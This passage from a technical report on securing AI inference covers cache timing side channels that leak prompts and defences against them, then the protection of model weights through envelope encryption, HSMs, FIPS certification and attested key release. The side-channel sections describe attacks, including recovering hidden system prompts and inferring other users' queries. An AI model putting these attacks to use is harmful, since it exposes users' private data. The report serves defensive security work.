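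PROMPTPEEK also needs a fairly quiet server. The recovered prompts became shorter when more than 200 simulated users together sent less than one request a second, because new requests pushed the victim's text out of memory. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud, where the attacker's requests might go to a different machine from the victim's. A scheduler like llm-d's reduces this obstacle because it tends to send a prompt to a machine that has already processed a similar one.

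EarlyBird targets the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application places before every user's message. The attacker is a user of the application who can also send requests directly to the engine behind it. Each ordinary message puts the system prompt back in the cache, so the attacker can take as many measurements as needed. A small language model, trained on similar system prompts, suggests the next token, and the attacker takes ten timing measurements for each suggestion. In Song and colleagues' tests, this method identified 99% of correct suggestions and wrongly flagged 0.3% of incorrect ones.

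EarlyBird's recovery was less complete than the 89% figure suggests. On the 100 of 200 prompts where it did best, it recovered fewer than 12 tokens on average, using about 111 requests per token. The longest recovery was 81 tokens. In most cases, the attacker would have had only the first few words of a system prompt. Song and colleagues attribute the short recoveries to the model that suggested tokens, which they had trained for only a few hours on one GPU. A better model would probably recover more.

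InputSnatch targets prompts made by filling in a fixed template. In the main test, a medical advice service filled the template with a patient's age, gender, disease history, symptoms and other details. The attacker used 110,000 real conversations between doctors and patients to learn which entries tend to go together, then guessed the fields in order. Guessing each field depended on having the earlier ones right, which partly explains why symptoms were harder to recover than diseases. Half of the test inputs came from the same collection of conversations, so other patients' details might be harder to guess.

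### How many guesses does it take?

Suppose the attacker wants to recover an unknown block of 16 tokens and knows nothing about it. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are

152,000¹⁶ ≈ 10⁸³

possible blocks. The cache confirms only complete blocks, so the attacker gets no credit for having 15 tokens right. This rules out brute force. If the engine matches single tokens, as SGLang does, the attacker can settle each token before moving to the next. The worst case is then 16 × 152,000, or about 2.4 million guesses, and a language model that predicts likely words reduces this much further. In PROMPTPEEK, over 90% of the tokens took fewer than ten candidates.

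Templates remove most of the protection that blocks provide. Addagada gives the example of a banking application that turns every request into the same sentence about an account number, so the attacker knows everything except the number. An eight-digit number has 10⁸ possibilities, whatever the block size. At 5,000 requests a minute, the rate limit that Zheng and colleagues assumed, trying them all would take two weeks, and the victim's prompt would normally have left the cache long before then. But if the first four digits identify a known branch, only 10⁴ possibilities remain, and trying them all would take two minutes.

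An attacker who already suspects a particular account number needs only one request to check it. The response time shows whether someone has recently asked about that account, which could itself be sensitive. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that one timing measurement is clear enough. The time saved may be too small to notice if the correct number completes only one extra block. The difference is much easier to see if the template continues for several hundred tokens after the number, because a correct guess then matches all of that text too.

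Larger blocks therefore protect free-form conversation better than they protect forms. Zheng and colleagues report that OpenAI was already using blocks of 128 tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek blocks of 64. Song and colleagues simulated a smaller change, in which SGLang would share text only in groups of at least four tokens. This reduced the proportion of tokens that an attacker could recover from 91.5% to 49%.

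### What do commercial services share?

In August 2024, Song and colleagues sent repeated requests to 11 commercial services and saw signs of prefix caching at seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As they describe the test, they repeated their own prompts, so the results did not show that unrelated customers shared a cache. By the end of that year, OpenAI's response delays were no longer a stable sign of caching. Song and colleagues also mention a larger audit in which Gu and colleagues found prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers.

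The main providers now keep customers' caches apart, but at different levels. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and warns customers that others in the same organisation may be able to observe timing. Anthropic used to separate caches by organisation and now does so by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account. Amazon Bedrock separates them by account, Google's Vertex AI by project and Azure by subscription. vLLM separates them only if the operator turns the option on.

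These rules stop one company from probing another's prompts, but they do not protect the users of a single application from each other. Many developers send all their users' requests through one account, and the provider then treats those users as one customer. Song and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek's live service with a document-summarising application they had built. One user of the application tried to find out which of 200 known documents another user had uploaded. The documents were 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, enough for the difference in response time to be measurable over the internet, and the attacker was right 89% of the time. A law firm's competitor using the same application could learn that the firm was reading a particular company's filings, without seeing anything the firm had written.

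Services that resell access to models can create the same problem. Promptfoo's *side channel*, an entry in the security company's database, summarises KeyPooling, a study in which one customer's requests reused another's cached text in five gateway set-ups. The researchers had configured these gateways to pool customers, so the study shows that pooling defeats the provider's separation but doesn't measure how many resellers pool customers.

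### Separating prefix caches, and the cost

The most reliable repair for prefix caches is to give each tenant a separate set of hashes. The operator computes a salt, a value that depends on the tenant's identity and a secret kept on the server, and includes it in the first hash:

*h*₀ = H(salt, block 0).

Every later hash in the chain depends on the first, so two tenants who send identical prompts get different hashes. An attacker's guess can then match only the attacker's own earlier prompts. Giving each tenant a separate tree in SGLang also works against PROMPTPEEK, because the victim's text no longer affects the attacker's place in the queue.

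vLLM added a setting for this, cache_salt, after the disclosure of the timing leak as CVE-2025-46570. The salt travels with each request, so the operator's gateway should set it, based on the account that the tenant has logged in to. If tenants could choose their own salts, an attacker who learned a victim's salt could get back into the victim's cache. A developer who cannot change the engine can get much the same effect by starting every prompt with a random code unique to each end user.

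Computing the salt takes only about a millionth of a second, but salting stops tenants from reusing each other's cached text. How much this matters varies a lot between workloads. Pennas and colleagues cite datasets in which 9% to 60% of requests could reuse a prefix from the same user, and up to 30% could reuse one from another user. Salting prevents only the second kind of reuse. In their own tests, separating users made almost no difference when people mostly repeated their own prompts, but left the cache with no hits when all the overlap was between different users. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CACHEPRUNE* that losing a match can make the first token take up to 14 times as long for a 10,000-token prompt on Mistral-7B.

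#### Sharing the part that everyone knows

Addagada suggests adding the salt later in the chain. If every tenant's prompt starts with the same 2,000-token instructions, the engine can share the blocks that hold them and add the salt at the first block that differs. Extrapolating from the A100 measurements, Addagada estimates that a prompt with another 119 private tokens would then take 41.2 ms, preserving about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. Nobody has yet measured the method in a running system, and vLLM has no setting for it. Addagada tested the security of salting in a simulation, in which attacks always succeed without the salt and never succeed with it. Those outcomes follow from how the simulation works, so the case for salting rests on the properties of the hash.

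Salting after the shared part of a prompt leaves that part open to guessing. This is fine for public instructions that every tenant has seen, but it would not protect a secret system prompt from EarlyBird, where the attacker is trying to discover the shared text itself.

#### Sharing until someone looks suspicious

CacheSolidarity records which user created each cached block and flags a block when a second user reuses it. From then on, other users can reuse the cached blocks that follow it only if those blocks hold text they sent themselves. An attacker who tries one name after another in a template therefore triggers the flag with the first guess and learns nothing from later ones.

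Pennas and colleagues built this into vLLM. Compared with separating users completely, it increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30%. On average it came within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing. It protected about 96% of the prompts containing secrets in four public datasets. The rest had a secret in the first block, or one that the attacker guessed on the first attempt.

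The test used a language model to make the guesses. An attacker who already suspects a particular account number could succeed on the first try much more often, unless another user has already triggered the flag on that template. CacheSolidarity can also switch itself off when the server is so busy that delays reveal nothing. That would be risky on an engine with SGLang's scheduling rule, because PROMPTPEEK relies on the order of answers, not their timing.

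#### Sharing everything except private text

Selective sharing tries to find the sensitive parts of a prompt and keep only those out of the shared cache. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), uses a series of automatic detectors and cuts up to 41% of the delay that full isolation adds. Pennas and colleagues built their own version because the original code was not public. It protected about 97% of prompts. When simple rules were not enough, a language model had to check the text, which took 1.8 seconds on average, and other users could not reuse the text until the check finished. The detectors also missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

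With ordinary prefix caching, one private word near the start of a prompt prevents the engine from sharing anything after it. CachePrune avoids this by reusing the cached keys and values for pieces of text in the middle of a prompt. These normally depend on all the text before them, so reusing them in a new context introduces errors. CachePrune recomputes the 25% of tokens in each piece that depend most on the earlier text, and leaves small errors in the rest. On an H100, this cut the time to first token from 1,554 ms to 342 ms on meeting transcripts, and from 1,675 ms to 705 ms on long stories. Answer quality stayed the same on the transcripts and fell slightly on the stories.

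Most operators should expect less than this. Wu and colleagues compared CachePrune with a system that shares nothing between requests, whereas a salted cache still lets each tenant reuse its own text. They also created the cached prompts by replacing only the sensitive words in the test prompts, which guaranteed a large overlap. On three sets of real conversations, with the privacy filter off, CachePrune could reuse 30% to 50% of the text.

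CachePrune keeps the tokens it marks as sensitive out of the shared cache, so an attacker could not recover any of them from it. A language model could still infer 2.2% of them exactly from the surrounding text. The more serious weakness is that CachePrune shares any private word its detector misses. A tenant with medical or legal data is better off with a fully separate cache, and selective sharing makes more sense for long public documents and instructions that many tenants use.

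### Why salting cannot protect a semantic cache

A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for questions that mean roughly the same thing. The software converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the closest stored question. If the similarity is above a threshold (0.8 by default in GPTCache, a common open-source version), the software returns the stored answer without running the model. A match takes a fraction of a second, while a new answer can take several seconds, so an attacker can detect a match much more easily than with a prefix cache. The attacker also doesn't need the victim's exact words, and may receive the answer the model wrote for the victim.

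Song and colleagues used GPTCache to test whether an attacker could discover that a named person had asked about a particular medical condition. The attack detected this 81.4% of the time with one question and 95.4% of the time with five differently worded questions. The average false-alarm rate was under 6%, but that average includes unrelated questions that were easy to reject. When the victim had asked about the same person with a different condition, five questions gave a false alarm 15.2% of the time. An attacker would therefore learn that someone had asked about the person more reliably than which condition the question mentioned. In a legal advice application, Zheng and colleagues recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of questions, depending on the area of law.

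Salting works for prefix caches because changing the input to a hash produces an unrelated number. It doesn't work for semantic caches, which match questions by meaning, because a salt doesn't change what a question means. The operator instead has to store each tenant's questions separately and search only that tenant's collection. This loses the savings from reusing answers to questions that many tenants ask.

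Song and colleagues propose replacing names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders before the search, then putting them back into the answer. This adds about 6 ms, or 4%, to a match. They measured only the delay and did not test whether the attack still worked. Even if the placeholders hide who asked, an attacker could still learn from the cache that somebody had asked about a rare disease or a planned merger.

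## How do managed keys protect stored model weights?

Shared caches can leak prompts, but stealing the model itself requires its weights, and the simplest place to find them is storage. Encrypting the files lets the model owner guard a 32-byte key instead of 140 GB of weights and all their backups.

Systems that protect stored weights with key wrapping usually use envelope encryption. A data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key (KEK), which stays inside the key management service (KMS), wraps the DEK.

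### Envelope encryption of a 140 GB model

Suppose a tenant wants to store its own 140 GB model in a shared cluster.

1. The tenant's software generates a random 32-byte DEK.
2. It encrypts the weights with the DEK, using authenticated encryption. This method adds a short tag to the encrypted data. During decryption, the software recomputes the tag, and a mismatch means that somebody has altered the data or used the wrong key.
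3. It sends the DEK to the KMS, which wraps it with the tenant's KEK and returns the result.
4. It stores the wrapped DEK next to the encrypted weights and erases the readable DEK.
5. When a server starts, it sends the wrapped DEK to the KMS. If the server has permission to use the KEK, the KMS unwraps the DEK and returns it over an encrypted connection.
6. The server decrypts the weights, loads them into the GPU and erases the DEK.

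The KMS handles very little data in this process. One wrapping method from Amazon Web Services (AWS) adds a 12-byte random value and a 16-byte tag to the 32-byte DEK, for a total of 60 bytes. AWS's KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes per encryption request, so passing the whole 140 GB model through it would take about 34 million requests. The server's CPUs are much better suited to encrypting and decrypting the model. At 3 GB per second, a plausible speed for one modern core, decryption takes about 47 seconds, and several cores can share the work.

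#### Splitting the weights into chunks

The most common form of authenticated encryption, AES-GCM, cannot encrypt 140 GB in one go. It combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits, which it computes from the key, a 96-bit number called a nonce, and a 32-bit counter. The counter goes up by one for every 16 bytes. Since AES-GCM reserves two of the counter's values, the most it can encrypt with one nonce is

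(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 2³⁶ − 32 bytes,

or just under 64 GiB (68.7 GB). Beyond that, the counter would repeat and so would the stream. A 140 GB model therefore needs at least three chunks, each with a fresh nonce.

If two chunks *P*₁ and *P*₂ used the same key and nonce, the same stream would hide both. An attacker could combine the encrypted chunks *C*₁ and *C*₂ to cancel it out:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂,

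where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. The result reveals how the two chunks of weights differ. Reusing a nonce can also let an attacker forge tags.

Smaller chunks are more practical because the server can check each one before using it and decrypt many at once. Split into 64 MiB pieces, the model has 2,087 chunks, and their nonces and tags add only about 58 KB in total. Each chunk's tag should also cover its position and the total number of chunks, so nobody can reorder or remove chunks unnoticed.

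Very small chunks can also exhaust the number of encryptions allowed with one key. When software picks nonces at random, NIST's rules allow at most 2³² encryptions per key, to keep repeated nonces unlikely. With 4 KiB chunks, encrypting the 140 GB model takes 34 million encryptions, so a key would reach the limit after about 125 such models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model owners are more likely than most users of encryption to reach such limits, because weights are so large. Generating a new DEK for each version of each model avoids the problem.

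### A separate KEK for each tenant

An operator can limit the damage from a stolen KEK by wrapping each tenant's DEKs with a different one. Someone who steals one KEK and the stored files can then decrypt only that tenant's models, whereas a KEK shared by all tenants would let them decrypt every model in the cluster.

This only helps if the operator also separates permission to use the keys by tenant. If one loading service can use every tenant's KEK, an intruder who takes over the service can unwrap every DEK. Ideally, each tenant's servers have their own identity, which can use only that tenant's KEK. Servers that hold many tenants' adapters can't be separated this way. For example, the GPU in *Scute* that held 1,024 tenants' adapters would need access to the keys for all of them.

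A tenant that leaves the service or suspects a break-in can revoke access to its model by disabling its key-encryption key. The key management service then will not decrypt the tenant's data-encryption keys, so no more servers can load the model. Servers that have already loaded it keep running, and the operator has to stop them separately.

Destroying the KEK makes every encrypted copy of the tenant's models unreadable, including forgotten backups. This works only if no other copy of the KEK survives and nobody has kept an unencrypted DEK or the decrypted weights. Deletion is irreversible, so AWS makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a key. In an emergency, a tenant should disable the key first.

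Replacing a KEK takes little work, because the KMS only has to rewrap the small DEKs and the encrypted weights stay as they are. However, someone who has the old KEK and an old wrapped DEK can still decrypt any weights they copied. The owner can re-encrypt the model with a new DEK, but that protects only against future copying.

The key management service (KMS) logs every request to unwrap a data encryption key (DEK). Serving engines load weights only at startup, so legitimate requests are rare. If a model has 50 running copies and each restarts once a week, they would make about seven requests a day. Any request that doesn't match a server startup is worth investigating. The log cannot show what a caller does with a DEK after receiving it. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

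### Tying a wrapped key to its tenant and model

Suppose tenant B can edit the record the operator uses to find B's model. B changes the record to point to tenant A's encrypted weights and wrapped DEK, then asks the operator to start the model. If the loading service is allowed to use both tenants' KEKs, it could decrypt A's model and serve it to B, even though B never had permission to use A's key.

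Encryption context prevents this. AWS's *Encryption context* describes it as a set of non-secret labels that the caller sends with each request. The labels could be "tenant: A" and "model: support-bot-3". The KMS does not encrypt them, but includes them when it computes the tag on the wrapped DEK:

wrapped DEK = Enc(KEK, DEK; tenant, model).

The KMS will unwrap the DEK only if the caller supplies the same labels that were used to wrap it. When tenant B requests tenant A's model, the loading service sends "tenant: B", so the tag does not match and the request fails. If the labels include a version number, they also prevent anyone from swapping in an old version of a model.

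The loading service must take the tenant's name from the account that made the request. AWS suggests storing part of the context next to the encrypted data so that it is easier to reconstruct later. If the service read the tenant's name from there, B could copy A's labels along with everything else.

A caller who is allowed to use the key can supply the right labels, so RSA Conference recommends this kind of binding as a complement to access controls, not a replacement. AWS lets a key's policy require particular labels, so an operator can restrict B's servers to DEKs labelled for B even when several tenants share a KEK. The labels also appear in readable form in AWS's logs, which helps an investigator see which model somebody unwrapped but makes the name of an unannounced model a poor choice of label.

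### What a hardware security module adds

If a KMS runs entirely in software, the KEK sits in the memory of an ordinary program, where an administrator, a software bug or a crash report could expose it. A hardware security module (HSM) keeps the KEK on a separate device. If the owner has marked the key as non-exportable, no command returns it in readable form, and many HSMs erase their keys if someone tries to open the case. The HSM does release the DEK, because the server needs it to decrypt the weights.

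An intruder who copies a KEK can unwrap DEKs on their own computer indefinitely without appearing in the KMS log. If the KEK stays inside an HSM, the intruder has to send requests through the KMS, which logs each one, and loses access to the KEK once the operator blocks them.

#### Storm-0558

Microsoft lost control of a key in this way in 2023. The key signed login tokens rather than encrypting weights, but a copy was just as useful to a thief. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the case. According to its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the stolen key to forge tokens and get into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and another 503 personal accounts.

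Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, and stopped doing so that year after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it work for business accounts too.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key but had not found the answer when the CSRB finished its review. In September 2023, the company said the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024, it corrected its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) to say it had not found a dump containing the key.

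The evidence that the key was not in an HSM is indirect but fairly strong. Microsoft still believed that a crash dump could have contained key material, which would be possible only if the signing software held keys in ordinary memory. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) also reports that the company has since moved its signing keys to HSMs and "virtualization-based security", a form of isolation within Windows, and now replaces them automatically.

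An HSM would not have fixed the flaw in checking tokens or stopped an intruder who controlled the signing service from using the HSM to sign forged tokens. Microsoft has since been moving the signing services into confidential virtual machines, which should make such misuse harder. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative* puts the move at about 95% complete for the service that signs business logins.

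### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

Buyers often judge HSMs by FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic products. Canada also uses the standard. Independent laboratories test each product, and a programme run jointly by the two governments issues the certificates. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly; no special physical protection, so software can qualify |
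| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering; operators log in by role |
| 3 | A strong case that erases keys when someone opens it; operators log in individually |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any side; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; multi-factor login |

A product can be "FIPS validated" without being an HSM. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* lists both HSMs and other validated products. One NIST certificate covers a software library for the Go programming language, at Level 1, with physical security marked "N/A". A model owner who wants an HSM should ask for the product's type and validation level as well as its certificate.

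The certificate applies to one product with a particular firmware version and configuration. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that the testers do not examine the application that calls the product or the rules about who may use its keys, so they would not notice a policy that lets every server in a cluster unwrap every tenant's DEK. The same blog post quotes an HSM maker's salesperson as saying that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs run them with FIPS mode off. That is one person's estimate, but it is a good reason to check the setting.

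#### The end of FIPS 140-2

Many HSMs in use have certificates under the older FIPS 140-2. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives 21 September 2026 as the day those certificates moved to NIST's Historical list. US agencies can keep using the products in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones. The move does not revoke the certificates or imply a flaw in the products. It may make no practical difference to an operator with no government customers. The rules for agencies are strict because NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated product as unencrypted.

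Replacements have been slow to arrive. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 products under review for FIPS 140-3 and 234 in laboratory testing, compared with 614 with full certification. It let cloud providers switch to a certified product, keep the old one, or adopt a new one before its certification is complete. A provider that keeps the old product or adopts one still awaiting certification has to record it as an open vulnerability.

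Products that can withstand attacks by a future quantum computer are even scarcer. A thief could steal encrypted weights now and keep them until decrypting them becomes possible. AES with a 256-bit key should resist such attacks well, so the weaker point is the connection that carries the DEK from the KMS to the server. Most such connections have relied on public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break, so an attacker who stole the files and recorded the exchange could later recover the DEK. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026. Only 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two new quantum-resistant methods for key exchange and signatures respectively, and just six of those were for HSMs.

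### Where should the KMS run?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS that protects a model's weights.

| Placement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own KMS, in the model owner's account | Easiest to set up; may already support checks on secure hardware | Whoever controls the account or the cloud may be able to use the key |
| A KMS on the model owner's own machine | Separate from the cloud account that holds the weights | The owner has to build and secure it, and servers must reach it over an outside network |
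| A KMS inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) that runs the model | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Hard to build, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

The first placement is vulnerable to the policy-edit attack, in which an intruder uses the owner's cloud administrator account to grant themselves permission to decrypt. The key never leaves the HSM during this attack, so neither the HSM nor its FIPS certificate prevents it.

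An owner who uses a cloud KMS can make the attack harder by giving control of the key policy to people who cannot read the stored weights, and by requiring a second person to approve policy changes. An alert on every change would also help, since changes should be rare. NVIDIA recommends a similar split for confidential computing, in which the people who run the key-release service do not administer the servers by default.

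Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that the cloud provider has physical and network access to its own KMS and could bypass the policy. Providers try to limit what their staff can do. For example, AWS (2016) designed some HSM commands to require signatures from several people. But a model owner cannot easily check such measures from outside.

Moving the KMS to the owner's machine stops an intruder in the cloud account from editing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it eliminates the risk of policy edits, which is a little too strong, because an intruder who takes over an administrator's account on the owner's KMS could do much the same thing. A small company may also be worse at securing a KMS than a large cloud provider. For many tenants, the cloud KMS with tightly controlled policy edits is probably the better choice, unless they need protection from the provider itself.

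The third placement gives the strongest protection from the provider, if the TEE works as designed. Where the TEE has no permanent storage, the KMS has to keep the key in memory and stay switched on. A power failure could then destroy the only copy of the key, and the owner would have to encrypt another copy of the model.

### What customer-managed keys cover

A customer-managed key is a KEK that the customer creates and controls, usually in the cloud provider's KMS, and allows another service to use. In 2025, Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI all let customers protect their fine-tuned models and some other stored data with such keys. Without one, the provider encrypts the same data with keys it controls.

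These keys do not cover the base model. The provider or AI developer that owns its weights decides how to encrypt them. A tenant that customises a base model with an adapter can therefore use its key to protect the stored adapter, but not the much larger base model. The option OpenAI announced in 2026 also covers customers' stored content, not OpenAI's weights.

The service can load the customised model only if it has permission to use the customer's key. The customer can withdraw this permission, and AWS lets customers limit it to requests with a particular encryption context. But while the permission lasts, the service can decrypt the model whenever it needs to. A customer who wants a separate check on each request can keep the KEK outside the cloud, on equipment that AWS's or Google's KMS contacts whenever a service needs the key. Some services don't accept such keys, and an outage of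 that equipment can stop the model from loading.

### Authorised callers and decrypted weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that, with a KMS, the ability to decrypt depends on authorisation in the KMS's policy rather than on "knowing the key". An HSM makes the key very hard to copy, but it cannot detect whether an authorised request comes from the owner's server or from somebody who has stolen that server's credentials. The KMS can require more evidence, such as an attestation of the software the server is running, before it unwraps a DEK.

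Managed keys protect the weights only until the server loads them into memory, even if the decision about whom to trust is perfect. An attacker who can read that memory doesn't need either key.

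## How can keys be released only to approved machines?

Attested key release requires the caller to prove which software it is running inside a TEE before the KMS sends the DEK. The KMS then encrypts its reply so that only that TEE can read it. Stolen credentials alone are therefore no longer enough to unwrap a DEK. The rest of the envelope encryption stays the same.

### From power-on to decrypted weights

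The TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for delivering a DEK to a TEE. The steps below follow that design and make one common addition, a random challenge used to check that the report is new.

1. As the machine starts, each stage of the software hashes the next stage before running it. The hardware adds each hash to a protected register: *r*ⱼ = H(*r*ⱼ₋₁, H(stage *j*)). Software can extend this chain but cannot set the register to a value of its choice. This process is called measured boot.
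2. The KMS sends the TEE a random number as a challenge.
3. The TEE generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its own memory. The hardware then signs a report containing the register values, the public key and the challenge.
4. The KMS checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the register values with a list that the model owner has approved.
5. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the DEK, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
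6. The TEE recovers the DEK with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

An attacker who controls the host can intercept all of this traffic, because the TEE's messages pass through the host's software.

| Attack | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Start a modified program that saves the weights | The register values no longer match the approved list |
| Forge a report on an ordinary computer | The attacker has no signing key certified by the manufacturer |
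| Replay an old report | It contains the wrong challenge, and the reply would need an old private key |
| Pass off another machine's report as one's own | Only the machine that made the report can decrypt the reply |
| Put the attacker's public key in a genuine report | The signature no longer matches |

These checks do not show where the machine is. An attacker could buy a server with the same processors, install the approved software and request the key. The request would pass every check, and the attacker could then tamper with the hardware, as in the TEE.fail attack. To prevent this, the KMS has to recognise individual machines as well as their software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a suitable record. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service for AI requests too demanding for its devices, and nobody can alter or remove an entry without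 leaving evidence.

### Keeping the approved list up to date

Attested key release is only as secure as the list of approved measurements. Someone who can edit the list can add their own software, so the policy-edit attack on a cloud KMS still works. The KMS must also reject TEEs running in debug mode, because that mode lets the operator inspect their memory.

Old software is a less obvious danger. After a model owner releases a fix for a serious flaw in the approved software, the flawed version still produces valid reports. An attacker who controls the host can start the old version, let it obtain the DEK and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). The owner has to remove the old version from the list, even if some servers then can't restart until the operator updates them.

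Every update changes the measurements, so keeping the trusted software small helps. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which most of the inference server stays outside the trusted area and can change often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the data, passes it to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) and encrypts the results. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, and signing requires a review by several engineers. At the time, not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, so Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. This design would not stop a cloud provider that tampered with its own hypervisor.

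The model owner also has to decide who checks the reports. If the cloud provider does it, it is vouching for its own machines. Google Cloud now lets customers of Confidential Space, its service for running attested software, use Intel's verification service instead (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*).

### Extending the protected area to GPUs

A TEE on the CPU is not enough, because the weights are in GPU memory most of the time. NVIDIA therefore gives the GPU its own TEE and connects the two. The GPU measures its firmware as it boots, sets up an encrypted session with the driver inside the confidential virtual machine, and produces its own signed report.

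Software in the CPU's TEE then decrypts the weights with the DEK and encrypts them again with the session's key. It places the result in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary host memory that the GPU can read. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the hardware firewalls that keep the host out of this protected area, where the weights are unencrypted.

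The KMS should check both the CPU and the GPU. If it checked only the CPU, a dishonest operator could attach a GPU with its protection switched off. The approved software would then copy the weights into memory the host could read, unless that software also checked the GPU. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a program inside the virtual machine collects the hardware evidence and sends it to a key broker. The broker passes it to an attestation service, which can use Intel's and NVIDIA's services to check each company's hardware. If the evidence passes, the program receives a token and exchanges it for the key.

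#### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Large models run on several GPUs, and NVIDIA has extended the protected area with each generation.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs in one server, in a mode called Protected PCIe | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (such as B200) | Several GPUs in one server | Encrypted on NVLink |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted on NVLink across the rack |

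VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale system with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. This matters most for models too large for one server. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential computing on Blackwell blocks direct RDMA transfers between a GPU and the network. Data going to a GPU in another server therefore has to pass through both servers' CPUs. This makes it harder to run prefill and decode on separate machines, because the KV cache has to take the same route. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect.

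#### Other accelerators

elsiejang1's early 2026 survey, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, found that NVIDIA's GPUs were the only accelerators with confidential computing on the chip itself. AI developers often run the same model on several kinds of chip. A thief can target the least protected kind, so TEEs on the others may not help much.

**Google.** At the time of the survey, Google's TPUs had secure boot but no confidential computing on the chip. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, November 2026) announced a TPU for confidential inference. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the 8tx as "coming soon", so customers cannot rely on it yet. The new TPU uses AMD host processors instead of Arm ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. AMD's support for confidential virtual machines is a plausible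 reason for the change.

AWS's Nitro system isolates virtual machines from Amazon's staff, and AWS can check which software is running before it releases a key. But elsiejang1 found no public evidence that Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips encrypt their memory or have a TEE like NVIDIA's.

AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine through TDISP, a standard for securely connecting devices to a TEE. The GPUs have no TEE of their own, so their security depends on the CPU's. elsiejang1 likens this to a fallback design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider "not airtight". The comparison is a little harsh, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic object mainly that the fallback sends data to the accelerator unencrypted, while TDISP encrypts the connection.

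### Running a proprietary model on a customer's premises

A bank may want to run a commercial model in its own data centre so that its records never leave the building. The model owner will want to stop the bank from copying the weights. NVIDIA published a reference architecture for this arrangement in 2026. The model owner delivers encrypted weights, and a key-release service provides the DEK only after checking the bank's machine. NVIDIA also sets out what each party must be trusted with.

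| Party | Trusted to | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Define the approved software and encrypt the weights | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer | Decide what data goes in and what to log | Unencrypted weights or their keys |
| Operator | Start the confidential virtual machine and keep it running | Unencrypted weights, their keys or the running machine's memory |
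| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Measure the software accurately and fix flaws | The keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | Control access, handle prompts and follow the logging rules | Unencrypted weights or their keys |
| Key-release service | Apply the policy and record each release | Administrator access to the servers, by default |

The customer may also be the operator, as in the bank's case. The customer then has the server in its own building, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks. The architecture therefore best suits customers that might be careless with the weights or have a dishonest administrator, but are unlikely to take a server apart.

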